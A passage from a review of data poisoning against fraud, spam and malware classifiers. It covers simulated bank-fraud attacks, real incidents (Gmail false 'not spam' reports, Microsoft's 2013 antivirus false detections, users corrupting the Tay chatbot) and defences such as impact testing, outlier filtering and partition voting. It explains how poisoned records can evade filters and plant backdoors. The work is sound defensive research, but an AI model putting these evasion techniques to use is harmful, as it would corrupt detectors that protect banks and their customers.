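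Even this result does not isolate the effect of retraining. The white-box attacker knew the schedule and waited for each update before starting the next round, so weekly retraining also gave it more rounds in which to raise the amounts. Weekly thefts usually grew by about 20% to 130%, but this does not prove that the models had become more permissive, because the researchers programmed the attacker to steal more each round if the bank let the transfers through.

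Random variation further weakens the comparison. When the researchers added an anomaly filter to the detectors, the change in average loss with limited knowledge ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. They attributed these changes to the choice of victims rather than the filter. If different victims can change the losses this much, the finding of "no substantial difference" between the schedules rules out only a large effect.

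The study is therefore good evidence that repeated, adaptive fraud can succeed against detectors that learn from their own mistakes, but much weaker evidence that this learning causes the losses.

### Complaints, chargebacks and late labels

In the simulation, a missed fraud kept its wrong label until the end. In the most costly case with limited knowledge, the victims lost an average of €12,900 each, and none complained. A complaint would have counteracted all three effects, because the bank could have frozen the account, removed the fraud from the customer's history and corrected the label before the next retraining.

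The usefulness of a complaint depends on when it arrives. The simulated bank labeled fraudulent transfers that the detector missed as legitimate at its next retraining, at most two weeks later. If it had waited two months before accepting that label, it would not have trained on any of the attacker's transfers during the attack. The attacker could still have evaded the detector, and the frauds would still have altered the customers' histories unless the bank also excluded them from the aggregated features. Chargebacks on card payments have the same timing problem.

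A bank cannot tell from the labels it already holds how many recent frauds it has missed. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves this by considering transfers that the model has approved and whose true labels have not yet arrived. The bank's records would look the same whether these transfers were all legitimate or all fraudulent. To estimate the current risk, the bank must assume some limit on how much fraud has changed since its last reliable labels.

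Deng proposes that investigators check a random sample of transactions, including some the model would approve. The bank would let the model approve or block transactions automatically only where enough recent checks supported it. In tests with simulated audits on three financial-crime datasets, and with no allowance for drift, the models decided 67–84% of cases automatically under this rule. People still had to review 24–46% of all cases, including the random checks.

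Deng designed the audits to measure risk, but they could also expose a poisoning campaign. Suppose the bank had checked a random 5% of approved transfers and investigators recognised every fraud they checked. The chance of finding at least one of the 64 missed frauds would have been about 96%, but only about 19% for a single customer with four missed frauds. Investigators would also have had a heavy workload of about 8,000 checks over two months, slightly more than the number of false alerts from the SVM.

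### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence in which the bank creates artificial frauds from random legitimate transfers. The bank keeps each transfer's amount and time, which a careful attacker can imitate. It replaces details that an attacker using their own device would find hard to copy, such as the recipient account, the IP address and the online session. It then runs the artificial frauds through the current detector, labels the ones the detector misses as fraud and retrains the detector with them.

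The method needs an initial training set free of the attacker's transfers. The bank must also know in general how such attacks work, though not which surrogate or strategy the attacker uses. The researchers chose the number of artificial frauds separately for each detector and kept false positives to at most double their original level.

| Detector | Change in losses, limited knowledge | Change in losses, full knowledge |
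|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −98% to −100% | −69% to −81% |
| Random forest | −72% to −100% | −64% to −76% |
| Linear SVM | −68% to −99.5% | −63% to −84% |
| Logistic regression | −48% to −88% | −19% to −71% |
| Neural network | −45% to −92% | −18% to −59% |
| Active-learning ensemble | −71% to +32% | −20% to −27% |

The defence improved XGBoost the most. With XGBoost as the detector, an attacker with limited knowledge stole nothing in four of the six tests, and €720 and €3,270 in the other two. The defence was less effective against an attacker with full knowledge, who still stole up to about €378,000 when the neural network was the detector.

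The active-learning ensemble benefited least from the defence. In one black-box test, its losses rose from €46,622 without the defence to €61,491 with it, an increase of 31.89%. The paper's introduction presents this figure as the smallest reduction, but the detailed results show an increase. The choice of victims could explain a difference of this size. The ensemble's losses were also low to begin with, and with the defence they never exceeded €61,491 in these tests, compared with up to €164,229 for the neural network.

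The defence increased false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. A bank with 7,000 false alerts over two months would have had about 900 to 5,800 more. For most detectors, the defence did not reduce the share of ordinary frauds they caught, so the main drawback was extra work for investigators and extra delays for customers.

The defence worked mainly by blocking the attacker's first attempts and was less effective once a fraud had passed. In one grey-box test against the SVM, total losses fell by 68%, but the attacker's remaining thefts grew by an average of 256% a week, compared with 83% without the defence. Paladini and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector had become used to the attacker's behaviour. The altered customer histories could have had the same effect. In either case, the method is better described as protection against evasion that also keeps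 many poisoned transfers out of the training set.

Neither of two existing defences helped consistently. The anomaly filter had few anomalies to detect because the attacker had designed the frauds to look like the victim's normal transfers. The other defence was a version of adversarial training from image recognition, which trains a model on inputs with small calculated changes. The researchers tested it only on the neural network. Average losses fell by 4% with grey-box knowledge and 6% with white-box knowledge, but rose by 13% with black-box knowledge. Small changes to the features apparently do not resemble a real sequence of fraudulent transfers.

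### An online shop whose customers set the labels

A fraudster has more control over labels when the label depends on whether a customer pays. F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action* describes an online shop that uses a model to predict whether customers will pay for their orders. An attacker can place orders and pay for some of them, which gives those orders the label "legitimate". The attacker can also change an order's label from fraudulent to legitimate by paying late or by persuading customer support that the shop made a mistake.

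This attacker can produce both labels, whereas the bank attacker can obtain only "legitimate", and only by getting a fraud past the detector. However, getting the label "legitimate" by placing orders means paying for them, and going through customer support means persuading the staff.

The shop is a hypothetical scenario, and the experiment used 200 artificial data points with two features each rather than orders. *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, a Help Net Security article about the same demonstration, reports that the experiment used 100 poisoned points to degrade each model's overall performance. The accuracy of an SVM with a curved boundary fell from 95% to 81.5%. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 91.5% to 53% according to F-Secure, or to 56% according to the article.

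Changing the classification of one chosen point took 21 poisoned points for logistic regression and 12 for the SVM. These were about 10% and 6% of the enlarged training sets, and the same percentages of a real shop's data would be a very large number of orders. The demonstration shows how poisoned points move a decision boundary, but not how many orders an attacker would need.

F-Secure concludes that simple models are easier to damage overall, while flexible ones are easier to mislead about a chosen case because they can fit a few odd examples. In the bank experiments, the attacker also wanted particular frauds to pass, but the two linear models were among those that lost the most money. Those losses included plain evasion, and the linear models raised fewer false alarms. The results therefore do not refute F-Secure's conclusion, but they suggest that a bank should not choose a model based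 on it.

### Fraud studies from 2025 and 2026

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports a much larger effect on a model that detects insurance fraud. Poisoning reduced the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%, and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, the attack reversed 5% of the labels.

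Only someone with access to the labels, such as an insider, could do this. The poisoning rate was also hundreds of times higher than in the bank study.

The published scores also imply that about 8% of the claims were fraudulent in the test before poisoning, but about 20% in the test after it. Accuracy, the share of frauds caught and the F1 score for frauds together determine this percentage. The test claims or their labels may therefore have differed between the two tests, in which case the poisoned training data would not account for the whole decline.

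*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) returns to evasion, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to find card payments that a detector will pass. It leaves delayed feedback from human investigators to future work, so it does not test what happens when a bank learns from the frauds it missed. Its developers are also studying classifiers that rely mainly on features the attacker cannot control or does not know. The artificial frauds in the Italian study tend to train a detector to rely on similar features, because they differ from real transfers only in details that an attacker finds hard to copy.

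## Incidents in deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

The attacks described so far were experiments in which researchers corrupted the data and could measure the result. Real cases are harder to judge because a company may discover that someone sent it bad data but not know whether its models learned from it. The strongest evidence would be a first-hand account of a detector that learned from corrupted data and then caused harm. The main public cases involve email filters and antivirus software, and none fully meets this standard.

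### False reports to Gmail

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes attacks that he and his colleagues at Google had seen. Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the Gmail filter would learn to let similar mail through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

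These attackers chose the labels themselves, which Huang and colleagues had warned malicious webmail users might do. Reports on this scale presumably require many accounts, and Bursztein describes very active black markets where criminals buy accounts and IP addresses.

His account is first-hand, but it shows only that the attempts took place. He does not say whether Google trained on the false reports, whether the filter changed or whether more spam got through. Gmail also combined several detectors, including a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier, so a change in one might not have changed the final verdict.

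Another spammer hid a list of reputable web domains in an invisible part of each message to make the message look trustworthy. This was evasion, but if Gmail caught such messages and trained on them as spam, it might also have started to treat the reputable domains as suspicious. Researchers deliberately exploited this weakness in early experimental attacks on Bayesian spam filters such as SpamBayes.

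Bursztein also counts false complaints and ratings as data poisoning. In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push down its ranking. An average rating can fall without any model being trained on the ratings, so this case is weak evidence about attacks on classifiers, but it shows how easily a group can corrupt data that a company collects from its users.

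### Microsoft's false detections of March 2013

On 6 March 2013, somebody fed Microsoft's automated antivirus systems hundreds of harmless files altered to look malicious, according to the company's own account in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013). The next day, its antivirus software began to identify three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

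Largely without human help, Microsoft's system analysed new files and wrote signatures, the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise malware. The altered files looked so much like the genuine ones that a signature written for an altered file also matched the genuine one.

Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe two waves of attack. The first, from 6 March to 12 April, consisted of about 300 altered files. The second began on 29 April and was still going on when they gave their talk in October. By then it had included about 2,000 junk files and had nearly caused another false detection. Microsoft had never seen any of these files on a customer's computer, and the senders had hidden the files' origin.

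Many antivirus vendors shared the files and wrote detections for them, and two of the files reached the August test set of AV-Test, an organisation that compares antivirus products. Batchelder and Jia point out that including them in the test gave vendors a reason to detect files that threatened nobody.

Both accounts describe the incident as poisoning, but the system they describe wrote signatures automatically, and neither mentions retraining a classifier. NIST counts a 2006 attack on a program that generated worm signatures among the first poisoning attacks, and the Microsoft case qualifies by that standard. It is the best-documented example here of corrupted data causing harm through a deployed detector.

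It is weaker evidence about classifiers, because a signature can depend on a few files while a classifier learns from its whole training set. In a set the size of EMBER, 300 files would be 0.05% of the data. The best backdoor in the malware experiments still worked more than half the time at 0.25%, five times that share.

### The allegations against Kaspersky

In 2015, Reuters reported that two unnamed former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow security company, of tricking rivals' software into flagging harmless files as malicious. According to iTnews' version of the story, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they said the company had done this for more than ten years, most intensively between 2009 and 2013. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees said that Eugene Kaspersky, the co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish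 smaller rivals that he believed were copying his software.

Kaspersky Lab denied ever running such a campaign and called the practice unethical. It said it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated its software into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete BS".

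The accusation against Kaspersky rests on two anonymous sources who declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the false detections at Microsoft. Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity he was not sure Kaspersky would have attacked rivals deliberately and questioned the timing of the anonymous claims.

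In 2010, Kaspersky publicised an experiment that tested whether rivals copied its verdicts. VirusTotal, which collects antivirus results and shares them with security companies, received ten harmless files and was told that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared the files dangerous. iTnews reports that Kaspersky created the files, while KrebsOnSecurity attributes them to a German computer magazine.

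Dr.Web ran a similar test without mislabeling any files. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory that they were clean. Sharov said that seven antivirus products flagged the files as malicious almost immediately, and that half of the products did so a week later.

These experiments matter for training data because malware labels often come from antivirus engines. If the engines copy one another, 14 matching verdicts may contain little more information than one. If the copied verdict is wrong, a vendor that uses those verdicts as labels would train its model to repeat the mistake. Copying is less likely to explain the malicious labels in the older EMBER data, which required detections from at least 40 engines.

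Other companies also received altered files. AVG's former chief technology officer said that they arrived in waves about four times a year for roughly four years, the last in early 2013, and that they stopped after AVG introduced special filters. Avast found many altered network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted "some fun". None of the companies identified the senders. Batchelder told his staff at Microsoft not to try, because he thought fixing systems that relied on trust was more important.

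### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2020 incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to many samples submitted to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had the same compilation time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. An unknown person had used a program that automatically rewrites code to produce variants of one original file.

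Several vendors classified the variants as ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. The catalogue entry concludes that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to recognise this ransomware family.

That conclusion goes further than the details support. The entry names no vendor or model, measures no change in detection and cites no references. A broken file harms nobody, so a wrong label on it does little direct damage. A model trained on many such files might become worse at recognising the real ransomware, or start to flag harmless files with similar code, but the entry describes neither. The sender's purpose is also unknown, since somebody testing the rewriting program or checking which variants the antivirus engines recognised could have left the same traces.

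The catalogue's clearest account of a system that learned from hostile data comes from outside security. In March 2016, Twitter users bombarded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, with abusive language, and it began to produce similar language unprompted in conversations with other people. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Some of Tay's abusive messages may have involved little learning, since users could also tell it to repeat whatever they wrote.

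In 2025, the security company Trend Micro submitted a case study to the catalogue, describing it as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" on an AI model hosted in the cloud. The case is difficult to classify because the description does not establish that a criminal carried out the attack or that the model was a security classifier. Trend Micro also found 1,453 AI models with exploitable vulnerabilities in registries that store and distribute packaged software. An intruder who can alter a stored model does not need to corrupt its training data.

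| Case | Quality of the account | Did a model retrain on the bad data? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | First-hand, with dates and numbers | The system wrote signatures from them; no retraining described | False detections for hundreds of thousands of customers |
| Gmail, 2017–2018 | First-hand but brief | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kaspersky's alleged campaign | Two anonymous sources; the company denies it | No retraining described | Rivals' software allegedly disabled customers' files |
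| Copying experiments by Kaspersky and Dr.Web | Both companies confirm their own tests | Vendors appeared to copy verdicts | None described |
| Ransomware variants, 2020 | Catalogue entry without references | Claimed, but no model named | Wrong labels on files that mostly did not run |
| Tay, 2016 | Catalogue entry with references, including Microsoft's own statement | It learned from its conversations | Abusive messages to users |

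None of these cases documents a targeted attack or a backdoor that hid later crimes from a security classifier, and none involves a bank's fraud model.

### What surveys can measure

Surveys can reach companies that would never publish an incident. They have also influenced the debate over how often these attacks happen. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that security practitioners have not prioritised defences against attacks on machine learning because real attackers use simple tactics. When presenting the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said it originated at a 2022 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. The seminar opened with a talk by K. Grosse on an extensive survey of machine-learning practitioners entitled "Why do so?".

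Survey answers depend heavily on the question. A company could reasonably name poisoning as the attack that would damage it most without ever having seen a case, so measuring experience requires asking whether the company has been attacked. Answers also depend on who responds, because a data scientist may never hear about an incident that the security team handled.

Even when a question about experience is well worded, respondents can report only the attacks they noticed. Suppose 10 of 200 companies have suffered poisoning, and each has a 20% chance of recognising it. About two will report it. If 2% of the other 190 mistake faulty data or ordinary evasion for poisoning, they will add nearly four false reports. The estimated rate will then be about 3% instead of the true 5%, and roughly two thirds of the reports will be wrong. Surveying more companies would make the estimate more precise but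 would not correct for the missed attacks or the false reports.

A survey gives better evidence of what companies fear and which defences they use than of how often poisoning succeeds. Researchers could learn more about success by asking respondents who report an attack which data the attacker changed, whether the company trained on that data and how it discovered the attack.

### The argument that poisoning is rare

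Apruzzese and colleagues say that abundant evidence from real systems suggests that attackers use simple tactics. Their argument carries some weight because the team includes people from Meta, the Norton Research Group and the security company Robust Intelligence as well as universities, according to the paper's poster. They want researchers to describe attackers more precisely and to consider the cost of an attack.

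Two cases in MITRE ATLAS show that simple attacks can be profitable without access to training data. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. He got past an automated identity check by wearing wigs in his photographs and the same wig in each matching selfie. In China, two people used bought photographs and software that animates still faces to deceive a tax office's face-recognition system, and fraudulently collected $77 million.

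Criminals can also buy underground services that help them evade detection. Bursztein describes some that test malware against all the main antivirus programs, and others that disguise malicious files and guarantee that no scanner will detect them. When the price of Bitcoin rose in 2017, people who wanted to mine it on Google's computers abused free trials, paid with stolen credit cards or took over customers' accounts through phishing.

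Criminals have a stronger financial incentive to evade a detector than to poison its training data. A criminal who evades it gets paid at once and can see that the method worked. Someone who poisons it must supply the data, wait for the next retraining and hope that it changes the model as intended. That work may be wasted if the vendor removes the data or changes the model. In the simulated attacks on an Italian bank, evasion alone probably accounted for much of the stolen money.

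The evidence on network intrusion is similar, but it covers only evasion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. A gradient describes how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, and calculating one normally requires access to the model. The 2026 paper adds that outsiders usually lack this access and that crude changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

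This is a strong argument against expecting attackers to copy the more elaborate laboratory methods, but a weaker one against expecting poisoning in general, which can be simple too. The spammers who reported their own mail as "not spam" did not need gradients, and neither does a fraudster whose undetected transfers enter the bank's training data by default. An attacker may poison a model without intending to. If criminals prefer simple methods, crude poisoning should be more common than carefully designed backdoors, which fits the Gmail and Microsoft cases.

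### The argument that successful poisoning goes unreported

The known cases may be a misleading sample, because each was discovered through conspicuous signs. Customers complained to Microsoft about their printers, Gmail received masses of false reports, and McAfee noticed a sudden rise in one kind of ransomware. An attacker who wanted a single program or payment to pass would try to avoid producing any of these signs.

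In the malware experiments, the backdoors barely changed the models' accuracy on ordinary files, so a backdoor in a deployed model could go unnoticed. If analysts later found malware that the model had missed, they would probably record it as evasion, because a missed file looks the same whether the attacker disguised it or poisoned the training data so that the model would accept it.

Even attacks with visible effects can be difficult to recognise. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from planted files was hard to assess, because antivirus software produces false positives for many reasons and companies often catch the errors after only a few customers have noticed. Missed malware has at least as many innocent explanations, and it does not prompt the complaints that customers make when a false positive disables something they use, such as a printer.

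Security failures can also give outsiders a chance to corrupt data unnoticed. In 2020, a researcher found that a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, let anyone register for access to the company's private code. The code contained credentials for cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. According to the catalogue's account, someone with access to the training data could have caused misclassifications of their choice. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone did, but a company that treated such a breach only as a leak might never check whether the intruder had changed anything.

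Companies that recognise an attack still have reasons to keep it private. Publishing the details could help other attackers and would show customers that the product had failed. The law may require companies to report some incidents, but only after somebody has identified them.

This argument would sound just as convincing if quiet attacks never happened, so the absence of reports is not evidence that they do. The experiments show only that such attacks are possible.

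Supplying the data can also attract attention, even if the later attack is hard to notice. A backdoor at a large vendor could require hundreds of thousands of files, far more than the roughly 2,300 in the two waves Microsoft described. A bank is an easier target in this respect, since the simulated attack involved only 64 missed frauds, but many real victims would complain.

For elaborate attacks, the evidence so far supports the first argument, but the frequency of small, successful attacks is unknown. Attackers have clearly tried to corrupt the data behind deployed detectors, and at Microsoft they caused harm. Whether any of them also caused a classifier to ignore a later crime cannot be determined from incident reports, because a company could report this only if it had investigated why the classifier missed the crime.

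### Auditing training data after a breach

A company can look for poisoned training data by starting with an attack that its model missed. If the attacker used a backdoor, the missed file contains the trigger, which gives investigators a clue they would lack in a general search. They can look for older training examples with the same unusual combination of features, then check who supplied them, when they arrived and whether they came in a burst.

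Investigators should next retrain the model without the suspicious examples. If the new model catches the file, those examples probably helped to hide it. If it still misses the file, evasion is the more likely explanation. Investigators should repeat the test with the same number of comparable examples removed at random instead, because retraining can change a borderline verdict by chance.

If poisoning is rare because evasion is easier, almost all missed attacks should still get through after the suspicious training data are removed. If quiet poisoning is common but unreported, removing those data should make a noticeable share of the missed attacks detectable. If vendors audited 100 randomly chosen missed attacks and found no poisoning, they could say with 95% confidence that it had played a part in fewer than about 3% of such cases, provided that the audit always recognised it. If the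 audit recognised only half of the poisoned cases, the limit would rise to about 6%. Vendors could test the audit's sensitivity by planting harmless examples in a copy of the training data.

After the 2013 attacks, Batchelder and Jia's team at Microsoft searched the previous three months for signs that somebody had used the same weaknesses to make the company's software flag a chosen harmless file. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also monitored reports from computers using the Tor anonymity network, in case attackers were sending false data that way, and found no evidence of it. The search covered only false positives, which are easier to find than malware that the software has wrongly learned to pass.

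A bank could run the same kind of test with frauds that customers reported late. It would reconstruct the training set as it stood before a later fraud, including the earlier frauds that it had labelled legitimate by default. It would then correct those labels, retrain the model and score the later fraud again, with the same customer history that the original model used. If only the retrained model flagged the transfer, the false labels probably caused the original model to miss it. Repeating the test with a corrected history would show how much the earlier frauds had helped the later one escape detection by making it look normal for that customer.

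## Tests of technical defences

Unlike an audit after a breach, other defences act before an attack has succeeded. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, divide them into methods that detect poisoning, either in the examples or in the finished model, and methods that produce a sound model despite it. Each method relies on an assumption about the attacker and tends to fail when that assumption is false.

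### Testing the effect of each example

The spam filter SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). The raw score is *s*/(*s* + *h*), where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate ones. A word that appears in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones has a raw score of 0.09. If an attacker sends 101 more spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.68, even though every label is correct.

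In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter associate tens of thousands of ordinary words with spam. They trained the filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages, enough to make it useless to most people. At a poisoning rate of 2%, however, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so an operator who checked message length would probably have noticed them.

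Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how training on each new message affects the filter. The researchers trained the filter on 20 messages, then on the same 20 plus the new one, and compared its errors on 50 other messages. They averaged the results of five such trials and rejected any message that made the filter clearly worse. The rule rejected every attack message they tested and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam.

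This was a small preliminary test, and the gap depends on the tiny training sets, because one message can have a large effect among 21 but almost none among 10,000. An operator would therefore need at least five short training runs for every new example, or five million a day for a bank with a million daily transfers. The test examples must also include the rare class. If 1% of transfers are fraudulent, a random sample of 50 contains no fraud about 60% of the time.

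The test examples must be clean too. Nelson and colleagues took their test examples from the filter's initial training mail, but an operator who suspected that mail would need a separate trusted set.

The rule failed against a more selective attack. A company bidding for a contract might send spam containing its competitors' names and products, so that the filter later hides their bids. These messages affect one future email and hardly change the verdicts on others, so the rule could not separate them from ordinary spam. The rule would have the same problem with a missed bank fraud that helps one later fraud to pass.

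Backdoors are equally hard to find this way. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared backdoors with random label changes on two sets of images. The backdoors worked at least 96.7% of the time but lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.3 percentage points, and usually by less than one. Changing 20% of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits by seven points.

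Random label changes are also easy to notice in network data. *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, a 2024 preprint by Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, tested the effect of changing 15% of the labels in an intrusion dataset. The accuracy of a decision tree fell by 15%, and its false positive rate rose by almost as much. Impact testing therefore suits availability attacks best.

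Testing a supplier's records as a group might reveal effects too small to see in any single record. Paracha and colleagues list an earlier method by Baracaldo and colleagues that divides the training data by provenance before filtering it. But a group test can detect only damage that affects the test examples.

Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping the poisoned mail and adjusting the scores at which the filter labels a message as spam. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the training mail.

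### Removing outliers

Discarding unusual records before training takes less computation. This defence assumes that poisoned records lie far from clean ones. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that attackers can break this assumption by placing their records close together or designing them to pass the filter.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks of this kind against five filters. Each filter removed the most extreme 5% of each class, but they measured "extreme" differently:

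- Distance from the centre of the record's class.
- Distance from that centre along the line joining the two class centres.
- Distance from the record's nearest neighbours.
- Distance from the main directions in which the data vary, as in the Abilene detector.
- How badly a model trained on all the data fits the record.

A filter that removes records without close neighbours fails if the attacker puts several poisoned records in the same place, because each then has close neighbours. Other filters remove records that are too far from the centre of their class. A few poisoned records can't easily move the centre, so the attacker looks for the most damaging position within the permitted distance.

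To pass the last filter, the attacker first looks for a bad model that still fits most of the clean data, then chooses poisoned records that this model fits well. If training produces a model close to the bad one, the poisoned records no longer stand out.

In these tests, the attacker added poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data. Even with the most effective of the five filters, a spam classifier's error rose from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. The filters stopped older attacks that were not designed to evade them. One of the new methods took only 27 seconds to find records that raised the spam classifier's error to 17%, so the computing time required does little to prevent an attack.

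Error rose from 1% to 8% on dog and fish images but hardly changed on the digits 1 and 7, as the bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues had predicted.

Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and could choose the labels. An attacker who submits files to a malware platform has less freedom. The attacks targeted linear models and aimed to increase overall error. A person reading the poisoned emails might have found them odd.

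Filtering also removes useful data. A filter that removes 5% of records would discard about 23,500 legitimate transfers and 240 of the 4,800 correctly labelled frauds from the 475,767 Italian bank transfers. Removing 5% at random would catch about three of the 64 missed frauds in the black-box example. The anomaly filter tested on that bank's detectors did not help consistently. Using medians, as the ANTIDOTE traffic detector does, avoids deleting records, but like filtering, it works best when the poisoned data is extreme.

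### Voting among separately trained models

Voting gives a guarantee that does not depend on what the poisoned records look like. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into *k* parts, train one model on each and take the models' most common answer. A fixed calculation on each record determines its part, so adding a record never moves the others. One inserted record therefore reaches one model and can change at most one vote.

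Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a transfer is fraudulent. Each inserted record can switch at most one vote from "fraud" to "legitimate", which reduces the lead by two.

| Inserted records | Worst possible vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40–10 | Fraud |
| 14 | 26–24 | Fraud |
| 15 | 25–25 | Depends on the rule for ties |
| 16 | 24–26 | Legitimate |

With a lead of *m* votes, the verdict withstands *m*/2 insertions if ties go to the leading class and (*m* − 1)/2 if they go to the other class, both rounded down. Altering a record counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting one record and inserting another, possibly in a different part. A vote of 40 to 10 therefore withstands seven alterations.

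The argument also works in reverse. If a bank's existing models vote 40 to 10, removing any 14 records from their training data would not have changed the verdict. Unlike the bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues, this guarantee can be calculated without knowing which records are clean. It extends to backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger would not change the verdict of models trained on clean data.

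A guaranteed verdict can still be wrong. If models trained on clean data would also have missed a fraud, the guarantee shows only that a small number of poisoned records did not cause the mistake. Voting therefore does not protect against ordinary evasion.

The price of the guarantee is accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on images:

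| Images | Parts | Accuracy on clean data | Insertions or deletions withstood for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

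The traffic sign results give the best hint of what would happen with rare frauds. The signs fall into 43 classes with about 900 training images each, so splitting the data into 50 parts leaves each model about 18 images per class, and 100 parts leaves about nine. Going from 50 to 100 parts lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points. It also weakened the guarantee, because poorly trained models disagree more often, which reduces the winning class's lead.

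The Italian bank would need at least 129 models, all in agreement, to withstand 64 missed frauds. Each model would be trained on about 37 of the 4,800 correctly labelled frauds, or about four if frauds made up 0.1% of transfers instead of 1%. Results on images can't be used to predict a fraud detector's accuracy, but a model trained on four frauds is unlikely to recognise many others.

In fraud data, unlike image data, one missed fraud could also affect several votes, because it alters the features of the customer's later transfers, which may belong to other parts. A bank could avoid this by assigning whole customers to parts, so that 30 compromised accounts could change at most 30 votes. It would then need at least 61 agreeing models, each trained on about 79 frauds. The guarantee would still not cover changes to the history of the transfer being classified.

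A defence can recover some of the lost accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. In Levine and Feizi's second method, every model learns from all the records without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. With the labels split into 250 parts, accuracy on the images of objects and animals was 90.3%, and half of the test images would still be classified correctly after 124 labels were changed. This method could suit a company worried about its labelling contractor, but not a bank whose attackers add their own transfers.

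Sparse data remain the main difficulty in more recent work. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) tests voting on a network of linked scientific papers, few of which are labelled. With the data split into 100 parts, accuracy fell to just over 20%. Training that also used the unlabelled papers generally restored it to 70–80%, but when an attacker could corrupt both labels and links, there was only enough data for about ten parts.

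The usual guarantee is also pessimistic, because it counts a model as compromised once a single record in its part of the training data changes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses the networks' internal details to calculate the most damage that changed labels could do.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned records any defence can tolerate grows with *N*/*n*, where *N* is the size of the training set and *n* is the number of records that the most efficient model needs to get a case right. If the conjecture holds, voting among such models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little room for a fundamentally better method. The conjecture fits the problem with rare frauds, because it implies that the more examples a model needs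 to learn a case, the fewer poisoned records it can tolerate.

### Looking for a backdoor inside the model

A backdoor may also leave traces in the trained model. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) look for these traces in a neural network that classifies network traffic (*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*). In this type of neural network, a neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so only some neurons are active for any one record. An active path is a chain of connections from a feature through active neurons to the output.

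For one record, the whole network acts as a weighted sum of the features. The contribution of each feature to the verdict is its value multiplied by its weight in that sum. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the contributions for every record that the model calls legitimate.
2. Group the records with similar contributions.
3. Compare each group with the largest one, and have an analyst examine the features that differ most.
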